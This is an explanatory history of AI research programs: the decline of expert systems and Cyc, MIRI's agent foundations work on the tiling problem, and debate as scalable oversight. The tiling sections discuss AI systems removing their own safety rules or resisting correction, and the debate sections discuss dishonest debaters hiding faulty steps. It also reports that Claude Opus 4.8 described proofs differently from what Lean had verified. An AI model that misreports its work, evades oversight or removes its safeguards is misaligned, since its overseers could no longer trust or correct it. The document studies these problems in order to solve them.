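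XCON appears to have saved DEC far more than it cost to maintain. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, and Feigenbaum put XCON's upkeep in 1987 at $2.7 million. But the cost of upkeep depends mostly on how fast the products change, while the savings depend on how many orders come in. A smaller manufacturer with an equally complicated catalog would have paid about as much for upkeep and saved far less.

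### How the backers left

In 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott of Yale told a conference panel what might go wrong. The Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, Japan would give up, the startups would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter". According to Haigh, it was coming true by the end of the decade.

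Companies that had bought shells to replace experts with software found that they had to hire AI specialists, who were scarce and expensive. By 1989 DEC, the industry's model customer, had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford a similar team. In the late 1980s, books referred to "expert systems" as often as to "artificial intelligence". References to both fell in the 1990s, but those to expert systems fell faster.

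DARPA gave up its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved its computing research toward high-performance machines, but it didn't abandon AI altogether. Brian McCune, who built expert systems for the military, recalled that officials discussed ending all AI funding in 1989 but kept it after hearing that one logistics program had saved enough to pay for 25 years of AI research. By the early 1990s, Japan's economy was in trouble and no longer frightened American politicians, but Feigenbaum denied that this had cost the field its funding. He thought Japan's Fifth Generation project had only given DARPA an "excuse" to continue a commitment to AI that dated from the 1960s.

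Universities kept teaching expert systems. In 1991 the main American computing societies made AI one of ten areas that every computer science student should cover, and Haigh, a student in Manchester at about that time, learned mostly expert systems and related methods. The founding institution also lasted, in a sense, since Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory stayed open until 2007, long after the program had lost its customers and much of its government money.

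### Did the idea fail, or the business?

McCune and Feigenbaum were speaking at a May 2018 meeting in California, where many of the industry's founders spent a session arguing about its decline. The transcript, Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), contains at least half a dozen explanations. The founders had an obvious interest in blaming something other than their idea.

Several of them blamed management. Feigenbaum said the field was too obscure to attract first-rate executives, and IntelliCorp, one of the companies he had cofounded, went through five chief executives. Others wondered whether professors should have been starting companies. But Paul Harmon, who had followed the industry in a newsletter, pointed out that vendors of PC and mainframe tools, who were not academics, faded at about the same time. Haigh compared the industry with relational databases, which also began in research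 laboratories and university startups. He said somebody would have become a billionaire in databases even if Larry Ellison of Oracle had not. Poor management can explain why a particular expert systems company failed, but it doesn't easily explain why none of them became as successful as Oracle.

Denny Brown of Teknowledge, another of Feigenbaum's companies, thought the industry had lacked a common standard like the database language SQL. McCune replied that standards come after success, and there had not been enough of it.

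Brad Allen of Inference Corporation blamed the early revenue. His company was taking in a million dollars a month almost as soon as it shipped its product, but most of the buyers were early adopters trying it out. Once their curiosity was satisfied, they decided that it cost too much or that they could do the work themselves. Harmon went further and said most companies had never needed an expert system. The others rejected this, and had successes to cite. Teknowledge built a system to spot trouble in the accounts of General Motors dealerships. When the client tested an early version on the books of a dealership whose bankruptcy had cost it $8 million, the system found the problem in records from long before the collapse. McCune said a client credited his $1 million signal-analysis system with saving $500 million.

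These cases are good evidence that rules could do valuable expert work for an organization with one very expensive problem, but weak evidence of a market for general tools. Brown conceded that his projects had needed graduates of Stanford's AI program, and Doug Lenat, who advised Inference, recalled that customers usually switched off its product's best features because they didn't understand them. The moderator also read out notes in which Feigenbaum had said that a broad system was not powerful enough and a narrow one had too few users.

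Feigenbaum's slogan was that the power lies in the knowledge, but the companies sold expert-system shells, which contained no knowledge. "We were selling reasoning, not answers," he said. Customers had to supply the knowledge, and they found this the hardest part. In 1987 the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, an AI enthusiast, asked Feigenbaum to tell Americans that it was "too hard to get the knowledge". Harmon added that once a company had the knowledge, it would be out of date within a year or two.

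The business failed largely because part of the idea behind it was wrong. General tools could sustain an industry only if expertise came in small, stable sets of rules that ordinary companies could collect and update cheaply. XCON is an extreme case, since DEC's catalog changed much faster than the infections that MYCIN diagnosed. But complaints about the difficulty of acquiring and maintaining knowledge were widespread, and better management would not have solved the problem.

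### Business rules

Some vendors survived by finding knowledge that was easy to get. A bank or government agency already has its procedures in manuals, so nobody has to interview an expert to get them. Programmers can write the procedures as rules for an inference engine to enforce. Harmon told the 2018 meeting that the companies selling this "business rules" software were old expert system vendors. The last he had heard, Wells Fargo had about 300 people working on rules. Companies that sold software for managing business processes later bought most of the vendors, and by 2018 the vendors' engines were part of that larger market.

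The new vendors disliked the name "expert systems". In *Isn’t the business rules hype just a re-labeling*, the credit-scoring company FICO defends business rules against the suspicion that they are just expert systems under a new name, and refers to the "expert systems fiasco of the 1980's". FICO argues that the old systems ran on exotic workstations, tried to solve whole problems by themselves and came with the vendor's own rules. The modern software, it says, runs on ordinary computers, handles small steps inside larger programs and lets customers write their own rules.

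The point about integration is fair, since Feigenbaum had failed to persuade the managers of Shell's main computers to allow an AI language onto them. But the point about ready-made rules does not fit EMYCIN, which was designed to come without rules, or XCON, whose rules concerned DEC's own products. FICO also concedes that business rules can form an expert system, and according to Software Memories, it ended up owning Neuron Data, an expert system company.

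"Relabeling" therefore reasonably describes what happened to the engine, but its purpose changed more. Expert systems were supposed to capture judgment that nobody had written down, whereas business rules mostly carry out decisions a company has already written down.

### CLIPS

NASA's Johnson Space Center ran into the same obstacles as the corporate buyers. By 1984 its AI section had built more than a dozen prototype expert systems, but few went into regular use. The tools depended on the programming language LISP, which ran on few ordinary computers, needed costly hardware and was hard to combine with other software. Vendors were slow to offer affordable versions in the common language C, so in the spring of 1985 the section wrote its own tool, CLIPS, in a little over two months. The section imitated the notation of Inference's commercial product without access to its code. Riley (1991)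 counted more than 3,300 users and three commercial products derived from CLIPS.

NASA stopped developing CLIPS in 1996, and the software has been in the public domain since. Gary Riley, who had designed its rule-based part at NASA, kept developing and maintaining it after leaving the agency, according to CLIPS's *About The Developer*. He didn't need a license or a buyer to do so. Users have kept other abandoned software going in similar ways. The current CLIPS website, *A Tool for Building Expert Systems*, offers manuals for version 6.4.2, a 2022 tutorial and links to user forums.

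CLIPS is clearly still maintained, though the research around it may have stopped. The newest item on its list of notable applications is from 2005, and its upkeep seems to depend heavily on one man.

Know-how that stayed inside companies did worse. Peter Hart, who had cofounded the expert systems company Syntelligence, told historians at the 2018 meeting that after its sale, what the company had learned never went back to the universities. He said that new graduate students did not learn it and that other people have had to reinvent much of it. Reid Smith, who had managed knowledge sharing at the oil services company Schlumberger, said that specialized software for storing expertise never caught on there, but that getting people to pass it on to one another worked.

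### Cyc

Lenat, a former Stanford researcher, thought that expert systems were brittle because they lacked common sense. In 1984 he set out to supply it by hand in a project called Cyc, sponsored by the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), an industrial consortium that the US government supported as an answer to Japan. *Linas Labor* (Knees, 2026) gives two examples of what Cyc had to include, that nobody can be in two places at once and that people hold coffee cups with the opening upward. The idea was to write such knowledge as statements of logic and combine them to reach conclusions (Wolfram, 2023, *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*). For example, if Ann was in Paris at noon, Cyc could conclude that she was not in London then, though nobody had entered that fact.

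Lenat estimated that an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years to encode. After that, he expected Cyc to know enough to learn everything else by reading.

When MCC began to fall apart in 1994, Cyc moved to a private company, Cycorp. Lenat kept the company fairly small and relied on funders he knew. At the 2018 meeting, Peter Friedland, a cofounder of IntelliCorp, suggested that Lenat had wanted to stay around long enough to find out whether he was right, and Lenat agreed. There were also attempts to reach a wider market. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) describes Lucid, a company that used Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies.

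Lenat died in 2023, but Cyc is still on sale, now as the kind of specialized decision software he set out to surpass. G2's product listing, *Cyc*, describes it as hospital software for assigning billing codes, contesting denied claims and choosing levels of care. AI Ecosystem's *Cycorp Company* also lists supply chains as a use.

Sources disagree about how much Cyc cost. Haigh writes that MCC spent more than $500 million, but Cycorp puts the cost of the first decade at $100 million. Yuxi Liu's history of the project, excerpted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), gives $200 million for the whole effort. The two lower figures are compatible, and Haigh's is probably too high.

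Liu also reports about 30 million assertions and 2,000 person-years of work. Lenat had therefore received roughly the labor he asked for, but the system that would educate itself by reading never appeared, though he repeatedly predicted that it was close. This was about as direct a test as a research program of this kind can get, and the result contradicted the claim that hand-coded knowledge leads to general intelligence.

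In Lakatos's terms the program was degenerating. He thought researchers could honestly stay with such a program only if they kept its record public, which Cycorp did not do well. Liu, in *Cyc*, complains of its "secrecy and insularity" and finds no evidence of general intelligence. The secrecy makes it harder to rule out that Cyc could do more than outsiders saw, but it also left other researchers with less to build on.

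Lenat was right that an intelligent machine needs a vast amount of everyday knowledge. Neural networks trained on text later acquired much of it without hand-written rules. Some other researchers had already moved away from hand-coding. In *Doug Lenat, the Cyc Project, and Permion Inc*, Sowa (2026) says that he and Lenat agreed on the fundamental issues but differed in methods and goals, and that since 2000 he and a colleague have put more emphasis on deriving knowledge from existing sources. Knees suggests that rules like Cyc's could still make today's AI models more accurate, which would be a much smaller role than Lenat had in mind.

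## What became of agent foundations after MIRI dropped it?

The harm from secrecy like Cycorp's was clearer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit that gave up two research programs within four years. MIRI had kept one almost entirely secret and published much of the other.

MIRI has changed direction often. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2013 it began to concentrate on agent foundations, the study of agents (anything that chooses actions to reach a goal) and of trust in them. In 2017 MIRI put most of its effort into a new, more engineering-heavy program, which it gave up in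 2020. Agent foundations continued on a smaller scale until June 2024, when the team left MIRI.

### Trusting a smarter successor

The field has worked on one problem since its early days. Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam and opens a gate only when it can prove that the town downstream will stay dry. Its engineers offer to replace it with a faster program that has the same goal and follows the same rule, and they let the old program decide.

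The old program has to trust the new one on general grounds because it can't check the new one's decisions in advance. If it could work them all out, it wouldn't need a replacement. In his funding request *Understanding Trust*, Abram Demski, who worked on MIRI's team from 2017 to 2024, compares this to the way people can trust a modern chess program to win although they can't predict its moves.

Researchers call this the tiling problem. A set of properties "tiles" if agents with those properties never choose to change them, whether by rewriting themselves or by building a successor without them. If an AI system would remove its own safety rules if it could, its developers would have to keep preventing it from doing so. Demski also hopes the same mathematics will show when people can justifiably trust an AI and when an AI would let people correct it.

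There is an obvious argument for trusting the new program. It opens a gate only after proving that the town will stay dry, and whatever it proves is true, so the town will stay dry. The trouble lies in "whatever it proves is true". Suppose both programs reason in the same logical system, *T*, and write □*φ* for "*T* proves *φ*". The old program would have to prove, in *T*, the statement

□*φ* → *φ*

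for every claim *φ* about the dam on which the new program might act. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like *T* can prove this statement only for claims that it can already prove outright. So the old program can vouch for a particular proof only if it could have found one itself, and it has no general grounds for trust at all. The simplest case is a false claim such as 0 = 1. Proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 would amount to proving that *T* is consistent, and Kurt Gödel had already shown that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

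The old program can get around this by choosing a successor with weaker logic. If it reasons in *T* plus an axiom stating that *T* is reliable, it can trust a program that uses plain *T*. But that program can only trust something weaker still. A program that starts with five such axioms, one on top of another, can approve only five generations of successors. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) discusses two earlier constructions that avoid this decline, in which each agent in an endless line can justify activating the next. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. For a program that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

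Most decisions rest on probabilities rather than proofs, so MIRI's researchers also looked for a version of the problem in which agents weigh probabilities. Demski tells this part of the history in *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for students. Probability theory lacked logic's well-studied tools for self-reference, so at first a probabilistic agent could not represent itself. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano published a way to do it with "reflective oracles", imaginary devices that can look ahead to the output of any computation, including the one consulting them. An agent with such an oracle can easily trust its successor, but only because it can see exactly what the successor will do.

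Logical induction, a 2016 method developed mainly by Scott Garrabrant, is more realistic because it assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities with more computation. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Garrabrant, describes the broader problem that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, unlike someone playing a video game from outside it.

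Demski has since lost interest in the approach based on proofs. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, and that it is better to show that a whole system's safety properties persist than to prove each action safe. In Lakatos's terms, he replaced much of the program's protective belt but kept its core, the idea that trust between agents is a mathematical problem worth solving.

### What each program left behind

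The program MIRI began in 2017 instead sought "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", in the hope of building powerful AI that people could understand and align from the start. This would have meant doing without gradient descent, the method of many small automatic adjustments that trains nearly all current AI. MIRI kept the work secret by default because it feared that publishing would help others build dangerous AI sooner.

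MIRI (2020) reported that the project had "largely failed". Nate Soares, its executive director, meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort, partly because it was moving too slowly for the time they thought was left. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to new experiments.

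Outsiders can use almost none of this. They know the program's aims only from a few phrases, and they know its leaders lost hope, but they can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. If the theory was wrong, someone else could spend three years finding that out again, and if the execution was poor, nobody outside MIRI can try to do better.

The record of agent foundations is much fuller, though far from complete. MIRI warned in 2020 that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole, and four years later Demski still wrote of "many unpublished results and ideas" on tiling. But MIRI had published enough for outsiders to start from, including logical induction, reflective oracles, and two frameworks that it called its most interesting public work of 2020.

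Garrabrant's **Cartesian frames** concern the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The usual model, which MIRI called the "cybernetic agent model", takes this boundary as given, with a fixed channel that carries observations in and actions out. In Cartesian frames, the boundary depends on how an analyst divides up the situation. For example, the analyst could treat a dam's computer and motors as one agent, or treat the motors as part of the world that the computer acts on.

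**Infra-Bayesianism**, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with agents whose models of the world are incomplete. An ordinary probabilistic reasoner modeling a river starts with a list of complete descriptions of it and shifts its confidence among them as data come in. If every description omits the farmers who draw water upstream, the usual guarantees no longer hold. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe the rainfall and leave the farmers' behavior unspecified, and the agent then plans for the worst they might do. The work is part of what Kosoy calls the learning-theoretic agenda, which applies the mathematical theory of learning to problems about agents. Kosoy described infra-Bayesianism as a way to use that theory on many problems that had seemed incompatible with it.

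About a month after he lost his job, Demski said that working at MIRI had left him somewhat burned out on highly secretive research. There had always been an idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was never clear to him what. He also thought that secret work goes much more slowly because it gets no feedback from outsiders, though some people at MIRI disagreed. He still did not want research published if it could make AI more dangerous.

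His view is worth taking seriously because he spent seven years there, but it doesn't show that secrecy caused the 2017 program to fail. That program was also more ambitious and its subject may have been harder, though secrecy did determine what remained after the program failed.

### Why the team left

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, summarized a change of strategy. MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt development of the most advanced AI for a very long time. It therefore made public communication and policy its top priority, though it said it would keep supporting several technical programs. In its *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said it wanted to convince policymakers and the public of an urgent need to shut down frontier AI development.

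In the same newsletter, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it internally, had come to doubt as AI advanced that this type of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and did not say anyone had found a flaw in it.

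Before parting with the team, MIRI's leaders considered giving it a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship. MIRI would then have held the group's money, including donations reserved for its use, and handled its administration. It already had such an arrangement with another research group, AI Impacts. MIRI decided that parting "made the most sense", without saying why.

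In the discussion below the announcement, a MIRI staff member wrote that the leadership did not have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and he expected it to sponsor more. He considered the existence of agent foundations "net-positive". That was one employee's opinion, but it fits the tone of the announcement. In Laudan's terms, MIRI had stopped pursuing the program without rejecting it.

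### What would a pause be for?

Several readers of the announcement objected that MIRI's two decisions were inconsistent. One pointed out that a pause in AI development is useful because people can do something with the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't at least be the team's fiscal sponsor if it thought someone would eventually have to solve these problems.

Another reader described the goal as the length of the delay multiplied by the rate of progress on alignment. If researchers gain ten insights a year, a five-year pause yields fifty. Doubling either the rate or the length yields a hundred, but without useful research, a pause of any length yields nothing.

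The formula doesn't show that MIRI should have kept its priorities. An organization should work on whichever number it can raise by the larger proportion, and after 2020 MIRI had little confidence that it could speed up alignment research. It also thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan it knew of seemed worse.

Soares and Yudkowsky also had a different use for a pause in mind, which was to find ways to make people smarter. They thought humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence, and that these smarter people could solve it instead. The first objector had anticipated this and replied that they would presumably want as much earlier work as possible. They would need it less if the pause lasted several decades, because they could probably reconstruct the field from its papers or do without it. In a pause of a few years, they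 would lose much of their time catching up, especially if nobody who knew the subject well was still working on it.

The objection is therefore weak against MIRI's change of priorities but much stronger against its refusal to act as the team's fiscal sponsor. Sponsorship would have taken some administrative effort, but with restricted donations it need not have taken money from the policy work. MIRI may have had other reasons to refuse, such as not wanting researchers and campaigners to be held responsible for one another. One reader saw this separation as an advantage of the split, since funders who disliked MIRI's politics might still support the research.

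One supporter of the team wrote but never published an open letter against the decision, arguing that this research might be critical and that somebody should keep it ready for a time when AI could help with it. He changed his mind after talking with the researchers, concluding that they would be healthier in an organization of their own, where they could raise money, control their budget and choose their agendas, than "crammed into an org which was not hopeful about their work". He had been trying for a few weeks to find them a fiscal sponsor and help them form an organization. They had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda, and he expected them to share only an umbrella organization at first. Another commenter thought that was the right place to start, because pushing the researchers toward one agenda too early could do harm.

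### Demski's search for money

Becoming independent cut into Demski's research time. He spent much of it in the first half of 2024 on the decision about the team's future, and later on grant applications and looking for jobs. People inside and outside MIRI advised him to carry on with roughly the same research, and he chose tiling as his main subject. Late that year, he knew of nobody else still working on tiling.

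He worked from an office that took up half of his bedroom. He estimated that he needed $144,000 a year, which was $60 an hour for full-time work plus health insurance for two people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given MIRI $903,000 in 2020, gave him $10,000 and then turned down his application. Readers pledged about $2,000 a month through the membership site Patreon, a sixth of what he needed.

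A private donor then offered $100,000. It took about six months and some lawyers' fees to work out how to transfer the money, until they settled on Manifund, a website that handles donations to projects of this kind. A fiscal sponsor handles such gifts, so some of this trouble came from MIRI's decision to turn down that option. By January 2026, according to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was asking for funding for 2027.

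In the spring of 2025 he took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program that did not pay him. Two of them, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, became his coauthors, and the weekly meetings continued after the program ended. He recorded most of the meetings but disliked listening to himself so much that he did not start publishing the recordings until the following January. He was also due to mentor in summer 2026 at MATS, a larger training program for alignment researchers.

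Others from MIRI moved into independent research or teaching. Garrabrant left with the team, and his logical induction is the basis of Demski's newest work. Another employee left around the start of 2026 to study technical alignment full-time with John Wentworth, who had repaired the good regulator theorem. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who researched alignment at MIRI for about seven years, mentored newcomers, although he believes alignment is too hard for humans to solve soon.

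### New results

A new theorem is the clearest sign that a mathematical research program is still active after its founding institution abandons it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved one about tiling in a paper for ILIAD, a conference on the theory of alignment. Their theorem concerns an agent that follows Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. Such an agent judges every choice by the beliefs it started with, as if it were carrying out a plan made in advance.

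This removes one common reason for an agent to rewrite itself. Suppose the controller of a neighboring dam will help our dam today only if it can tell from our program's code that we will release water tomorrow in return. Once the help has arrived, an ordinary program has no reason to release the water. If it foresees this, it will want to change its code today so that it will release the water tomorrow. An updateless program needs no such change, because releasing the water was part of the best plan from the start.

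Write *u* for how well things go by the agent's own standards, and E for the value that the agent expects. If *m* is any action that changes the agent's own code and *a* ranges over its ordinary actions, the theorem says that

E[*u* | *m*] ≤ max E[*u* | *a*].

The best ordinary action is at least as good as any change to the code, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, though it may be indifferent. The result depends on several assumptions. The least realistic is that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs at once, which would let it foresee everything its successor would do. A real program can't do this, which was the original difficulty.

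A second paper, which Demski wrote for the 2025 conference, relaxed a different assumption. In the earlier paper, actions that change the agent's code were a separate class whose effects were certain. Now any action might disrupt the agent's computation, and the agent has to estimate the probability. This is closer to real life, where a program can damage itself by accident. Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

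*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned paper, takes up the assumption of unlimited knowledge. Suppose the agent misjudges what its own later choices will be worth, by at most some amount *ε*. Following this error through the original proof gives

E[*u* | *m*] ≤ max E[*u* | *a*] + *ε*.

The error carries over without growing. If the agent faces such decisions repeatedly and learns by a form of logical induction, its remaining incentive to rewrite itself shrinks toward zero on average. The argument still requires either that the agent's choice in one situation reveal nothing about what it will do in another, or that the agent be forced to explore.

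Both the average and the exploration are a problem for safety. An average can approach zero while the agent still makes an occasional bad choice, and an agent that removes its safety rules once may never get them back. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent doesn't know, and few people would want an agent that controls a dam to do that. Still, the paper tries to remove the weakest assumption from a recent theorem, which is the kind of work an active research program needs.

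Sam Eisenstat, another of MIRI's former researchers, has worked on a different obstacle. Most models of trust assume that the two sides share the same concepts. If an AI's concepts differ from people's, it may promise to prevent "harm" and mean something else by the word. Eisenstat's 2025 paper, *Condensation*, is about how agents form concepts. According to *Elementary Condensation*, a reader's introduction to the paper, the central claim is roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts are in a set of data, and that any two agents that organize the data well enough will agree on it.

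For example, if many of the thousands of thermometer readings from one region fall at about the same time, it is shorter to note once that a cold front passed than to record each drop separately. Two forecasters who both summarize the readings efficiently should each end up with something equivalent to the cold front, even if they never speak. *Condensation*, Demski's review, compares Eisenstat's theory with Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, which has similar goals. In early 2026 Demski wrote that most of his hope of soon defining ideas such as agency and alignment precisely came from Eisenstat's theory. So far the theory is mathematics about ideal summaries, and whether trained AI systems come close enough to the ideal is a separate empirical question.

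Demski also thinks that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism could help with cautious agents. A "quantilizer" chooses at random among actions that score well on an imperfect measure of what people want, because the top-scoring action may exploit a fault in the measure. But a quantilizer might have reason to turn itself into an agent that always takes the top-scoring action, and infra-Bayesianism may offer a way to show that it would stay cautious.

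### Mathematics with AI's help

Demski's newest work models people and AI as two logical inductors, one representing human knowledge as it grows and the other an AI that improves over time. In *What Comes with Cheap Math*, from mid-2026, he reports on two months of work with a newer collaborator, Anson Berns. They translated existing results on when one person should defer to another's judgment into this setting, which gave them an abstract test of trustworthiness. They then applied the test to particular proposals, with Berns looking mainly for ones that fail and Demski for ones that pass.

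They left most of the mathematics to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, and had it check the proofs in the proof language Lean. Demski felt that the model had passed a tipping point and that he could now simply keep making progress, but he couldn't say whether this was faster than working the old way. He had not read the Lean proofs or even the statements of the theorems, relying instead on conversations with the AI about them. Several times he found that what the AI had described differed greatly from what Lean had verified. Lean can guarantee that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the theorem the researcher wanted or that the assumptions are realistic.

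He was therefore rewriting the results by hand, and he listed what the model still lacks. For example, it ignores predictions that help bring about what they predict, and it uses a simpler decision theory than his papers on tiling do. It also covers only whether an AI has been given the right objective, not whether training would make the AI adopt it.

In an unpublished 2024 letter, the supporter had argued for keeping agent foundations ready until AI could help with it, and within about two years it could. One person with modest funding and a few collaborators can now try out far more mathematics than before. Judging which of it matters is still slow and depends on people who have thought about these problems for years. The projects of 2017 were secret, but Demski released his AI conversations, summaries and recorded meetings before he had finished checking the results, and invited others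 to continue from them.

### AFFINE and the small donors

Few people have that kind of judgment, so several of the field's supporters are trying to train more. AFFINE, a month-long seminar, took place in the Czech countryside in spring 2026. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) set out the plan. Its creator, Mateusz Bagiński, was a programmer before he turned to agent foundations, and he had studied with Benson-Tilsen on a research fellowship. The seminar covered alignment theory in general, but Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors, so it probably passed on some of MIRI's tacit knowledge to people who had never worked there.

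Thirty participants spent much of the month explaining topics to one another at whiteboards, using an app to find someone who understood a given subject. The organizers had trouble convincing them that nobody would judge them on what they produced. Halfway through, the organizers paused the event to tell participants that they were focusing too much on presentable results and too little on the problem itself.

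Before the seminar, the researcher Johannes Mayer had warned that people escape from hard problems into easier study, such as learning linear algebra, which is difficult but has a clear path. He thought the organizers had no account of the skills that alignment research needs or how to teach them. Bagiński replied that they knew of the danger and would try to pass those skills on, though he did not expect most people to acquire them.

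The participants' ratings were very high, but they are weak evidence that the seminar produced capable researchers. It will take years to find out whether it did, and the organizers had said in advance that they expected no promising new research within the month. Benson-Tilsen, who recommended the project to donors, thought some of what people learned might be wasted unless some of them could continue for a year.

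Money for that year has been harder to find. In February, a private funder covered the seminar's $179,520 budget, about $6,000 per participant. The organizers wanted up to $1.6 million for the full program, in which about ten participants would continue as fellows for another eleven months. In the middle of the year, the fellowship was still only a plan.

Much of the other support is similarly small. Richard Ngo, who was also a mentor at the seminar, reports in *My 2025 Donations So Far* (2025) that he gave $20,000 toward agent foundations conferences. A funder of work on superintelligence alignment offers grants mostly below $50,000, according to *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence*, and $50,000 would pay for about four months of Demski's time. A larger source may be *Lightcone Commons*, a new platform that expects to direct about $20 million in its first round and accepts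 applications from individuals. But agent foundations has to compete there with any other cause the platform's donors might prefer.

The organizers have scheduled a second seminar for January 2027. In its latest request, AFFINE asks donors to pay its three core team members the minimum wage for two months of preparation.

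## What became of the alignment programs that began at OpenAI?

MIRI's researchers mostly needed time and a whiteboard, but OpenAI could also offer alignment researchers some of the most capable AI models in the world. Three well-known research programs began there, all concerned with scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge. Amplification builds a strong overseer out of many calls to a weaker one. Superalignment, the newest and most expensive, aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research itself. The people who led these programs have all left OpenAI, and the programs moved elsewhere in very different ways.

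### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates its proposal with a question about where to go on vacation. One AI system answers "Alaska", and a human judge who hears only that cannot tell whether a better answer exists. A second system, which gains only by winning, proposes Bali. The first points out that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge has to follow only one line of argument to its end, rather than consider every argument about every destination.

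Systems trained by playing this game against each other should learn to tell the truth if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his coauthors called that condition their central claim and said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting.

They also had a mathematical argument, in which a computer program *H* takes the place of the human judge. *H* runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that longer questions don't slow it down too badly. Working alone, such a program can answer the questions in a class called P. If it only has to check a solution that someone else has found, it can handle the class NP, which almost everyone believes is larger. A debate about a question *q* between two perfect players, Alice and Bob, corresponds to the formula

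∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …).

Alice can open with a statement that leaves her an answer to whatever Bob replies, and so on through each turn, until *H* decides in her favor. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

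Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a false answer. There are 172 primes between 1 and 1,024. Suppose Alice says there are 173. The judge can test a single number but has no time to test a thousand, so Alice must give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two counts have to add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range about a million times as large would need only twenty more splits.

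Irving and colleagues stressed that the theorem is only an analogy. It assumes perfect players with unlimited computing power and a judge who always applies the rules correctly. In their one small experiment, two programs debated which handwritten digit a hidden image showed, each revealing single pixels to an image classifier to support its answer. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The goal was debate in ordinary language, but the language models of 2018 were far too weak for it.

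### Irving's next three employers

Geoffrey Irving, the paper's first author, took debate with him to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he worked on a weakness in the theorem. Even an honest Alice has to know the correct number of primes, which would take an enormous amount of computing for a very large range. If honesty takes much more computing than bluffing, training may reward the bluffer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), which Irving wrote with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras, presents a version in which the side arguing for the right answer can expect to score higher even when its computing time is limited. The result also covers processes that involve chance. Irving and colleagues had conceded in a 2018 footnote that the halving trick could not handle these when the debaters had to simulate a process step by step.

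Irving then joined the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and became its chief scientist. He took up a problem that Christiano and Beth Barnes had run into at OpenAI. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In 2025 Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras proposed a debate in which the second system only has to estimate how likely each step is to be true, not find the faulty one. Their guarantee holds if the correct argument doesn't depend on tiny differences between those estimates. The three had kept working together after Irving left DeepMind, so his change of employer did little to disrupt the program.

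Human judges have limited time, so the amount of a debate they have to read also matters. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to inspect only about log *n* bits, where *n* is the size of the problem. Doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed number of bits. Human judges will need more, since a person can rarely make sense of a few isolated bits of an argument.

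In June 2026 Irving and others from the institute founded a nonprofit called Sequent with Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. They renamed it Resolution two weeks later because, Irving said, a friend had just started a company with the same name. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and wants to raise $100–150 million at first, with automated research accounting for much of the cost.

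At its launch, Resolution had a plan for debate but no new theorem. Its founders want to combine the theory of debate with the theory of learning, because honesty may be the best strategy in the game, but that only helps if training finds it. In 2018, Irving and his coauthors simply hoped that it would. Eight years later, the program has much better theorems, but this is still one of its main untested assumptions.

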